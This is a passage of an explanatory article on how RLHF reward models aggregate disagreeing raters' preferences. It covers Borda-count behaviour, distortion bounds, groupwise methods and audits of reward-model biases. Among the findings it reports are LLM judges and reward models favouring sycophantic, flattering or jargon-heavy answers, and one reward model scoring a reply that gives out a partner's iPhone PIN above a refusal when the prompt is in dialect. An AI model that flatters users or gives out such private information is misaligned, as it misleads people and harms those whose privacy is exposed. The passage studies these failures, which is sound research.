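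Most prompts contrasted secular with traditional values, or individual autonomy with economic and physical security. In all five countries, the average position was close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly towards one side. A requirement based on the average American's choices could therefore suit neither religious nor secular Americans very well. The researchers deliberately made the answers differ in values, so the survey shows that people disagree when given such a choice, but not how often this matters in ordinary use.

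Researchers can also ask people what they want, which doesn't limit them to choosing among the answers they are shown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that stated wishes vary most consistently with gender, education and cultural region. For example, men were less likely than women to ask for politeness. But someone who asks for politeness may still choose a blunt answer that solves their problem, so stated wishes can't replace data on which answers people choose.

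None of these studies extracts a written list from each group's choices on the same pairs and tests it on both groups. A developer could do so in four steps:

1. Show the same pairs to both groups, with the same instructions, and set some pairs aside.
2. Use the same method and language model to extract a list from each group's choices on the remaining pairs.
3. Test both lists on both groups' choices on the pairs set aside.
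4. Shuffle the raters into random groups and repeat the extraction and testing many times.

The last step is necessary because extraction can produce different lists from similar choices. If each list predicts its own group's choices better than the other group's list does, and by a larger margin than with random groups, the lists reflect a real difference between the people.

PRISM can't support this test because it has only one rater per prompt. Community Alignment might, using the prompts that at least ten people judged. But ten raters could include only one or two members of a small group, so the developer would have to combine many prompts or recruit more people from that group to judge the same answers.

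## How does a reward model combine people who disagree?

A developer who knows which students need financial aid can compare what those students want with what the others want. Usually nobody has recorded that information, so the developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices. The model then gives each answer a single score, even if the answer suits some people but not others.

### What the reward model doesn't see

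In the college example, the hidden context is whether a student needs aid. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count raters' random mistakes as hidden context, because the data doesn't show which choices were mistakes.

The researchers trained three reward models to measure the effect of hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

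| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at predicting the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of choices fell between the other two. However, the researchers had to hide the context themselves, because most of the harmlessness prompts in the original data were attempts to get a harmful answer, and a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard the rater had used. They hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the prompt gives no clue to the context, as when a student asks about colleges without mentioning money.

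### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

In the Borda count, an old voting rule, a voter who ranks three candidates gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. The candidate with the most points wins. Ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by how often, on average, each one beats the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in this order. They assume unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. They also assume that the model can score each answer independently, whereas in a real network, changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of similar ones.

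The proof looks at the scores that make the loss as small as possible. For one pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted chance of winning minus the actual win rate. At the minimum, these slopes add up to zero for each answer, so:

sum of the answer's predicted chances of winning = sum of its actual win rates

If A has a higher actual total than B, it must also have a higher score. Predicted totals have to match actual ones, so A's predicted total must be higher than B's. If A's score were no higher than B's, its predicted chance would be no better than B's against any third answer and at most 50% against B, so its predicted total couldn't be higher.

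If one answer wins every comparison, no finite score satisfies the equation. The researchers therefore allow a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the argument.

The theorem covers the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two reward models with the same order can still train different assistants when training penalizes drifting from the starting model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B, which gives B a score lead of 0.41, and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best-scoring assistant writes B 60% of the time. If the weight is 0.1, it writes B 98% of the time, so a modest majority of raters can produce nearly uniform answers.

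### When the more popular answer does less good

The votes in the college example don't record how much the choice matters to each student. Suppose we could measure that on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Students | Benefit from A (covers aid) | Benefit from B (leaves it out) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who don't need aid | 0.9 | 1 |
| 20 who need aid | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Answer A does more good on average, because the 80 students lose little by reading about aid and the other 20 lose a great deal without it. But if each student picks the answer that benefits them more, B gets 80% of the choices. The fitted reward is then higher for B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

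A better formula wouldn't solve this. If B gave the 20 students a benefit of 0.9 instead of 0, its average benefit would be 0.98 and it would be the better answer, but the votes would still split 80-20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when people always choose what benefits them more, no fixed method can always rank answers by average benefit using only their choices, even with unlimited data.

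The reward model does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are random, independent from one answer to the next, and spread in the same way for every answer. The college example fails the last condition because benefits range from 0.9 to 1 for A but from 0 to 1 for B.

The mismatch arises because the Borda count replaces each person's benefit from an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers. With only two answers, the preferred one gets the same percentile whether it is slightly better or far better. With many answers, very large benefits and harms still tend to count for less than they would in an average. The researchers don't think this is always a fault, because an assistant that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

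Using average benefit as the target also needs a justification. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It states that a group ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' benefits if the group's preferences about uncertain outcomes obey the usual rules of consistency and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Weighting members equally, as an average does, requires the further assumption that everyone counts the same.

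### How a third answer changes the winner

The Borda count also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose 60 students prefer B and 40 prefer A, so the reward model favours B. The developer then adds answer C, a clumsier version of A that everyone finds slightly worse. The 60 now rank the answers B, A, C, and the 40 rank them A, C, B. If an answer gets one point each time a student ranks it above another answer, A now has 140 points and B has 120, so the reward model favours A.

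| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

A overtakes B although nobody has changed their mind. A reward model fitted to these win rates scores A about 0.31 higher than B, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer A to B, when in fact 60% prefer B.

If the students' benefits from A and B are the same as before, the new winner has the higher average benefit, but only by luck. A clumsier version of B would have favored B instead, giving it an average win rate of 80% and A only 40%. This matters in practice because developers often compare several answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If the model writing those answers tends to mention financial aid, many of them will be near-copies of A.

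The example also shows that the Borda count differs from majority rule, since B beats both of its rivals and still loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority and the average benefit agree on every pair, yet the reward model scores a different answer highest. Answer X gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing. Answer Y gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, and answer Z gives everyone 2. X has by far the highest average benefit, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 90% of people prefer Y to Z, which raises Y's average win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for X, so the reward model favors Y.

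Y is mildly useful to nearly everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the voting rule's tendency to favor consensus may partly explain why some assistants feel like "the safe average". This explanation is a prediction from the rule, and deliberate safety training could also make an assistant bland.

### How much benefit can be lost?

In the college example, the best answer has an average benefit of 0.92 and the reward model's choice has 0.80, a ratio of 1.15. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large this ratio could get. They define a method's distortion as:

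distortion = (best achievable average benefit) / (average benefit the method delivers), in the worst case

A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the best achievable average, whatever the users are like.

Such a guarantee is possible only with some assumption about how people choose. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), without assumptions about benefits, no rule that always picks the same winner from the same votes has bounded distortion. With many voters, the best rule that uses chance picks an option at random.

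Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's benefits lie between 0 and 1, and that users choose inconsistently, with more mistakes when the difference is small:

P(user picks x over y) = σ(k × (benefit from x - benefit from y))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, but each user has their own benefits. The number k, written β in the paper, sets how consistently users choose the answer that benefits them more. If a user choosing between a worthless answer and an ideal one picks the worthless one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6.

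This inconsistency helps because it reveals something about how strongly people feel. With k at 4.6, the 80 students who slightly prefer B would choose it only 61% of the time, while the 20 who need aid would choose A 99% of the time. On average, B would get about 49 of the 100 choices, so A would win narrowly. With k at 10, the 80 would choose B more consistently, and B would win again with about 58 choices.

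Choices still understate strong preferences, because the curve flattens. At k = 4.6, a difference in benefit of 0.1 raises the probability 11 points above 50%, while a difference of 1 raises it only 49 points, so a difference ten times as large has little more than four times the effect. If the curve were a straight line, average win rates would reveal average benefits exactly.

The flattening limits every method. Suppose 2.3% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. At k = 4.6, every pair of answers splits 50-50. The special answer has 2.34 times the average benefit of the others, but if each user supplies only one comparison, nothing in the data identifies it, so a method can only guess, and with many answers the guess will nearly always be wrong.

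Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It doesn't give answers scores, and instead looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. The proof replaces the curve with straight lines that bound it from above, which at k = 4.6 gives:

win rate of x over y - 0.5 ≤ 1.149 × (average benefit of x) - 0.49 × (average benefit of y)

Let x be the Nash mix and y the mix with the highest average benefit. The Nash mix wins at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. The highest average benefit is therefore at most 1.149/0.49, or about 2.34, times the Nash mix's average benefit.

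Gölz and colleagues' proof for reward models uses this inequality twice, which gives a limit of 2.34², or about 5.5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the limit for the Borda count to 4.69, twice the Nash figure. This lower limit also applies to a reward model if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, as the Borda theorem assumes.

In the table, c stands for (1 + e^(-k)) / (1 - e^(-k)), which is close to 1 unless k is small.

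| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | At k = 4.6 | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | (k/2) × c | 2.34 | At least as high |
| Nash learning | (k/2) × c | 2.34 | (k/2) × c |
| Reward model | More than (k/2) × c, at most k × c | Between 2.34 and 4.69 | Can grow exponentially with k, or without limit |

The last column matters because developers limit how far the assistant drifts from its starting model. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which most comparisons involve an excellent answer that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other two answers then depend mainly on how often they beat the excellent one. One of them is ideal for a tiny minority and useless to everyone else, while the other helps the majority a little. The minority's favourite can beat the excellent answer slightly more often and so get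 the higher score. Since the assistant can't drift far enough to write the excellent answer regularly, training steers it towards the minority's favourite instead of the answer that helps the majority.

In that case, the answers being compared are very different from those the starting model writes. Developers often use the starting model to generate the answers for comparison, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when they do. They also raise a concern about LMArena, which ranks models with the same formula but compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Such uneven sampling can make the distortion unlimited in the worst case, though they don't show that it has distorted LMArena's rankings.

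These figures describe populations that the researchers designed to produce the worst result. Nobody knows how common such populations are, so the figures don't show how much benefit a typical reward model loses. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out the errors a reward model makes when it generalizes from one prompt to another. A real value of k would also be hard to establish, because that requires knowing how much people benefit from the answers they choose between.

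### Guarantees for separate groups

The average can be good even when one group gets very little. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the Nash guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance. A user can belong to several groups at once, such as women, parents and people under 30.

GLHF keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. Training a separate assistant for each group wouldn't work, because someone in three groups would need three different answers. Whenever a user makes a comparison, GLHF updates the mixes for all of that user's groups. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most (k/2) × c, which is the best factor possible for the whole population. If almost everyone in a group shares the same favourite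 answer, and the limit on drift allows the assistant to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

In the college example, an assistant that knew who needed aid could give A to the 20 and B to the 80. The average benefit would then be 1, compared with 0.92 for the best single answer. But the developer needs to know each user's group during training and when the assistant answers. A student who hasn't mentioned money would still be placed in the wrong group or in none.

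Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated each rating as the benefit that person would get from the coffee, used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, and measured how well each method served six overlapping groups. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with GLHF, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Nash learning improved the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random service would have.

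These losses are far smaller than the worst-case bounds. In a version with k set to 4, GLHF's figure was 1.09, compared with a bound of 2.07. But the experiment limited how large the losses could be, because no method could give a person the same coffee more than about 73% of the time. Choosing a coffee also has lower stakes than finding out how to pay for college.

A second study is closer to how AI assistants are used, but it had no human participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with Nash learning.

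### Do reward models register disagreement?

In theory, a reward model's scores should at least show when people are divided. If the model learns from all the raters' choices, two answers that split raters 50-50 should get equal scores, and an answer that nearly everyone prefers should score much higher than the alternative.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind Community Alignment) checked whether this happens, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one of them felt strongly, in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

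Most of these disagreements didn't look like mistakes. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, format in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. About a fifth involved a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation. A single pair could have several causes.

The researchers then trained reward models and tested whether a small gap in scores identified a divided pair. The AUC here is the chance that a random divided pair has a smaller gap than a random pair on which raters agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

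| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on the majority's choice | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every rater's choice | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, a large public model | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, a large public model | 0.400 | – |

All the scores are below 0.5, so the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger when people disagreed. Training on every rater's choice didn't help, although in theory it should have, possibly because the test used new pairs. To give a divided pair a small gap, the model would have to predict from the text alone that people will disagree about it.

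The text contains some of that information. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, achieved an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref. LLM judges had a similar problem to ordinary reward models. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs with strong agreement, though on HelpSteer2 it did so somewhat less often when people disagreed.

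These reward models date from 2024, and the ones the researchers trained were small, so the results may not hold for newer models. The results still show that a developer can't assume a large gap in scores means broad agreement.

### The incentive to misreport

When there are more than two answers to choose from, people who understand how their choices will be combined may be able to get a better result by lying about which they prefer. With only two, lying can't help, because voting for the answer you like less only makes it more likely to win.

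In the earlier example with answer C, 60 students prefer B, but A wins with an average win rate of 70%. All 60 think A is better than C. If 21 of them say the opposite, A beats C only 79% of the time, and its average falls to 59.5%. B's average is still 60%, so B wins. The 40 students who prefer A can't lower B's average in the same way because they already rank B last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this weakness of the Borda count as a risk for reward models. The calculation is harder in practice, because a rater usually sees one pair at a time and doesn't know which other answers are in the pool. But a rater who wants less about financial aid could simply reject every answer that mentions it, even when that answer is more accurate. The theorem shows that raters can have a reason to do this, but it doesn't show whether they do.

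A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat misreporting as a harm that one person does to others, and identify two kinds of strategyproof rule. The first takes a separate vote on each choice the assistant faces and counts only which option each person prefers. Exaggerating has no effect, so this rule removes the incentive to lie. But if the majority decides, it picks B in the college example, which doesn't help the students who need aid.

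The other rule is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when it alone decides the outcome. But Alipour and Goyal show that the rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. Each person's favourite may be nearly worthless to everyone else, and with more options there are more such favourites to pick from.

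### The case for counting choices equally

Despite its failures, the Borda count is simple and treats raters alike. It also performs well compared with other voting rules when people are assumed to choose inconsistently. Alipour and Goyal show that its worst-case distortion doesn't grow with the number of answers. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, does worse because similar answers split the vote. Its distortion grows either with the number of answers or exponentially with k.

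Giving more weight to people who care more is also harder than it looks in the college example. The benefits of 0.9, 1 and 0 were invented, but a real developer would need a way to compare one person's benefit with another's. If the developer asked people how much an answer mattered to them, anyone could exaggerate to gain more influence, which isn't possible when each choice counts once.

Combining many people's choices also averages out mistakes. Suppose one answer is better for everyone, and each rater independently recognises it 70% of the time. A majority of five raters will pick the better answer 84% of the time, and a larger group will do better. This is a strong reason to follow the majority on a factual question with one correct answer.

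Collecting more data doesn't help when people disagree because they need different things. In the college example, the 20 students who choose A aren't making a mistake. Asking another thousand students from the same population would only make the developer more certain that most of them prefer B.

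## Whose opinions do trained reward models favour?

Anyone who knew the 80-20 split in the college example could predict that a reward model trained on those choices would score answer B higher. People who download a reward model rarely know which raters' choices it was trained on or how those raters split. They can still audit the model by giving it answers that express different opinions, or describe different people, and comparing the scores. An audit shows which opinions or people the model favours, but finding out whether the raters caused this takes a further experiment.

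### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from PRISM and OpinionQA that people had already answered. OpinionQA contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the US.

One of the Pew questions asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The four answers run from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Elle had each model score the question with each answer in turn, then turned the rewards into shares with a softmax:

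share of an answer = exp(its reward) / (sum of exp(reward) over all the answers)

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 would get shares of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Elle then compared the model's shares with the shares of people who gave each answer:

alignment = average over questions of (1 - distance / largest possible distance)

An alignment of 1 means the shares are identical. On OpinionQA, the distance accounts for the order of the answers, so "probably" is closer to "definitely" than "definitely not" is. The PRISM answers have no such order, so Elle used a distance that doesn't depend on order.

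Overall alignment with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for one from the OpenAssistant project. Alignment depended much more on the model than on the demographic group, but the models tended to rank the groups similarly. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

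The models' rankings agreed closely for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but less for education (0.42) and hardly at all for citizenship (0.05). The finding about education is therefore less secure than the one about income.

### What the alignment figure measures

A reward model can get a high alignment score with almost no preference among the answers. Suppose a question has four ordered answers from "very bad" to "very good". One group's choices, in that order, are split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and another's are split 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. A model that gives all four answers equal rewards has an alignment score of 0.97 with the first group and 0.75 with the second. A model that puts all its weight on "very good", the second group's most common answer, also scores 0.75 with that group.

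Some reward models produce nearly equal shares because they score answers on a narrow scale. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models' scores for the same one-word answers. The variance was about 12 in one model and below 0.001 in another. A softmax would give the second model's answers nearly equal shares, however consistently the model ranked them. Elle tested different models, but differences in scale could also explain part of the range from 0.732 to 0.930.

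Fairly flat shares could also explain part of the models' agreement about groups, because models with such shares will all match internally divided groups better than united ones. The poor rankings of some religious groups and of people with strong ideologies fit this explanation, although Elle didn't test it. A simple check would be to include an artificial model that gives every answer the same reward and see how it ranks the groups.

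Elle argues that the relative results matter most, because training depends on which answers score higher, not on their absolute scores. But the order of the groups doesn't determine the order of the answers, so two models could rank the groups identically and still favour different answers to many questions.

A survey answer also differs from an assistant's reply. A high reward for "probably happen" predicts that raters would like an assistant to say so, not that they believe it. On a contested subject, many people may want an assistant to describe several views or decline to answer, but Elle left out the option of refusing. The main experiments used a single prompt format, which Elle checked against alternatives on one question. The models were already dated when the paper appeared, since Elle ran them between March and November 2024.

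Elle then tested whether prompts could make the models reflect a particular group's views. The prompts described a person ("I was born as a female"), instructed the model to answer as a member of a group, or added a survey question about the trait with its answer. Across 180 groups, the effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the extra text. Adding a line saying that the student has little money probably wouldn't be enough to make these models score answers higher for including information about financial aid.

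At least one newer reward model does score responses differently depending on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. If every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out in training that compares answers to that prompt. But the model also gave responses higher scores when they suited the version of the prompt they were paired with, so training on its scores would teach an assistant to answer the two people differently. That would help a student who needs financial aid, but it could be unfair when the attribute is irrelevant to the question.

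### Opposite biases that cancel out

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) avoided the problem of scale by recording only which of two answers scored higher. They tested 16 reward models, as well as 11 assistants that were trained directly on preference pairs and so provide an implicit score. They examined five of the reward models more closely, all of which had good results on the standard benchmark RewardBench.

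One of their tests uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with several possible continuations. In an example that Elle reproduces, the context introduces a man as an Arab from the Middle East. One continuation calls him a pacifist, another says he is probably a terrorist, and a third is about a dog. An unbiased reward model would score the anti-stereotypical sentence above the stereotypical one about half the time.

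Four of the five models came close to that, with figures between 45% and 49%. The table breaks down the result for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with the published log-odds converted to percentages.

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
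| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure makes the model look neutral because it averages leanings in opposite directions. The religion result is based on few pairs and could be due to chance, but the others are more reliable. Of the 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the reverse of either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the opposite.

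A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's work. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM was almost evenly balanced, so a developer who ran only this test would have missed its leaning towards gender stereotypes. On StereoSet, it favoured them in about two-thirds of pairs, the strongest leaning of the five models.

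Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at recognising relevant text. InternLM2-7B avoided them most, but it scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four models scored the coherent sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs.

That result changed when the prompt asked for a continuation. InternLM2-7B then favoured the irrelevant sentence in only 13% of pairs, and its rate of favouring anti-stereotypes fell from 59% to 45%. The Skywork model's rate of favouring male pronouns fell from 73% to 61%. In a separate test of everyday moral judgements, adding an instruction to the prompt raised the largest of the five models from 39% accuracy to nearly 100%. Audits that use one prompt format, as Elle's main experiments did, may therefore measure the effects of the format as well as the model's preferences. The gender and occupational results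 on StereoSet were steadier, as every model that had a leaning under the new prompt leaned the same way as before.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez think the direction of the pronoun bias depends largely on the individual training run, because the five models are biased in different directions even though their preference data partly overlaps. But the models also differ in base model and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the run.

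Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with better performance on tests of safety and morality, with a correlation of 0.80. They also correlated with avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but not with avoiding gender stereotypes. The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same family, such as those built on Llama 3. A model's family predicted stereotype avoidance better than its RewardBench score did, which suggests that some of a reward model's leanings predate its training on preference data.

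### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested how much the starting model still affects the reward model after training, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They trained pairs of reward models with the same preference data and settings, one in each pair built from Google's Gemma 2 2B and the other from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

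They then had the models score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They looked at agency words such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. The Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma model did, and communion words lower. When the models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Differences between raters can't explain the remaining gap, because both models learned from the same choices.

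More data narrowed the gap between the two models, and in runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to bring them close together. PRISM has far fewer comparisons than that, so a reward model trained on it alone might keep much of its base model's leaning. Training on 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between either model and a third model, based on Qwen. Two reward models from other developers still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

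The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. To measure it, the researchers used a result about reinforcement learning. When training maximises reward with a penalty for drift, the best possible assistant multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an amount that grows with its reward. The calculation also works backwards, so any two models imply a reward that would turn one into the other. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it is:

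implied reward = log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

If Gemma gave a word a 10% chance and Llama gave it 20%, the implied reward would be log 2, or 0.69. Very rare words can have huge ratios that don't matter in practice, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability in the two models. With this weighting, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked next to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

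This is the clearest evidence in any of these audits about where a leaning comes from, because only the base model changed. But comparing base models reveals only their differences, so a bias that Llama and Gemma share wouldn't show up. The results also don't show which reward model is closer to the raters. And a preference for "freedom" over "love" as a one-word answer may have little effect on advice about college applications, which the study didn't test.

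### Low scores for identity groups

The preference data may explain a different pattern that Christian and colleagues reported in 2025. They compared the rankings of ten reward models with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. People ranked "Black people" around 203rd of more than 7,000 items, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

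The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear often in the unsafe answers that raters reject. A reward model could then learn to penalise the name instead of the abuse around it. This would be an error in how the model learns from raters' choices, since a rater who rejects a racist answer isn't expressing dislike of the group. The error would come from data that developers collect to make assistants less harmful.

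The study can't confirm this explanation because developers had documented the training data too poorly for anyone to trace a low score to particular examples. The website's users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context. The models had to score "Black people" as an answer to a question asking for the single greatest thing, person or concept ever. A low score could partly reflect the oddness of both the question and the answer, but the size of the gap is still hard to dismiss.

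### How models exaggerate surface features

The raters, their data and the finished model are easier to compare on style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, which makes accidental differences less likely. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data.

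Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable, since people also disagree with one another, but on jargon and vagueness the models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance. On list formatting they disagreed on only about 15%, because people liked lists about as much as the models did.

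The researchers also checked how often answers with these features had won in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Raters may have chosen the answers with jargon because they were better informed, rather than for the jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers that differed in little except the feature, people on average slightly disfavoured the versions with more of it. The correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was -0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

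Part of this exaggeration comes from how the study counts preferences. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% rate for jargon exactly would score the version with jargon only 0.18 higher. But if nothing else differed, that version would score higher in every pair, so the study would count a 100% preference for jargon. The small difference still matters, because training an assistant on the scores can turn a weak association in the raters' choices into a consistent habit.

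Sycophancy was an exception for the reward models, which favoured it slightly less often than people did. The study's three LLM judges favoured the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A rubric extracted from users' choices could therefore lead to more flattery than those users want, depending on which judge applies it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the losing answer was rewritten to contain more of a feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The extra pairs teach the model that a feature is bad, which is a mistake when people like the feature or the model already favours it less than they do.

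### Penalties on dialect

A reward model may also judge answers less reliably when the text is in a dialect that its training data rarely includes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used fixed rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts into the dialect, along with the chosen and rejected answers to each. If the models had handled both versions equally well, they should have picked the same answers.

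All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored the refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave out a PIN higher when the prompt was in African American Language. Mire and colleagues also report that the models favour replies in mainstream English even when the prompt is in the dialect.

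The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is more mixed. All 17 models scored the original answers higher than machine translations into the dialect, often by a wide margin. But students who spoke the dialect had rated similar translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalising awkward text. On 2,365 pairs with human-written versions in both varieties, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American Language higher. This test is also limited, because the models scored the texts without a prompt.

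None of these tests shows whether the raters caused the problem. Raters who don't speak the dialect may have judged it unfairly, as people have when labelling text for toxicity. The preference data may have contained too little of the dialect for the models to learn from, or the base models may already have handled it poorly. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train reward models from one base model on different sets of choices, including choices by people who speak the dialect. Those speakers could also say whether they want an assistant to reply in it, which researchers can't learn from the scores.

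## Should what users prefer count as what a good answer requires?

Even if a reward model reproduced its raters' choices perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whether an assistant should follow those preferences, because the data records only what people chose. In the college example, "prefer the answer that leaves out aid" matches 80 of the 100 choices, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant should follow it.

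### From a choice to an obligation

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases his objection on the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do or believe can't by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. He concludes that developers can't make an AI system ethical just by having it learn from existing choices.

To turn the students' choices into a requirement, a developer has to assume several other things:

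- The students chose B because it left out aid, and not for some other reason.
- They would still want aid left out if they had the relevant facts and time to think.
- An answer that gives them what they want is good for them.
- Nobody else has a claim that outweighs theirs.

A developer could replace most of this list with the single principle that a good answer is whatever its users prefer. The argument would then be valid, but the principle is a moral claim, and no amount of preference data can show that it is true.

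### The case for following preferences

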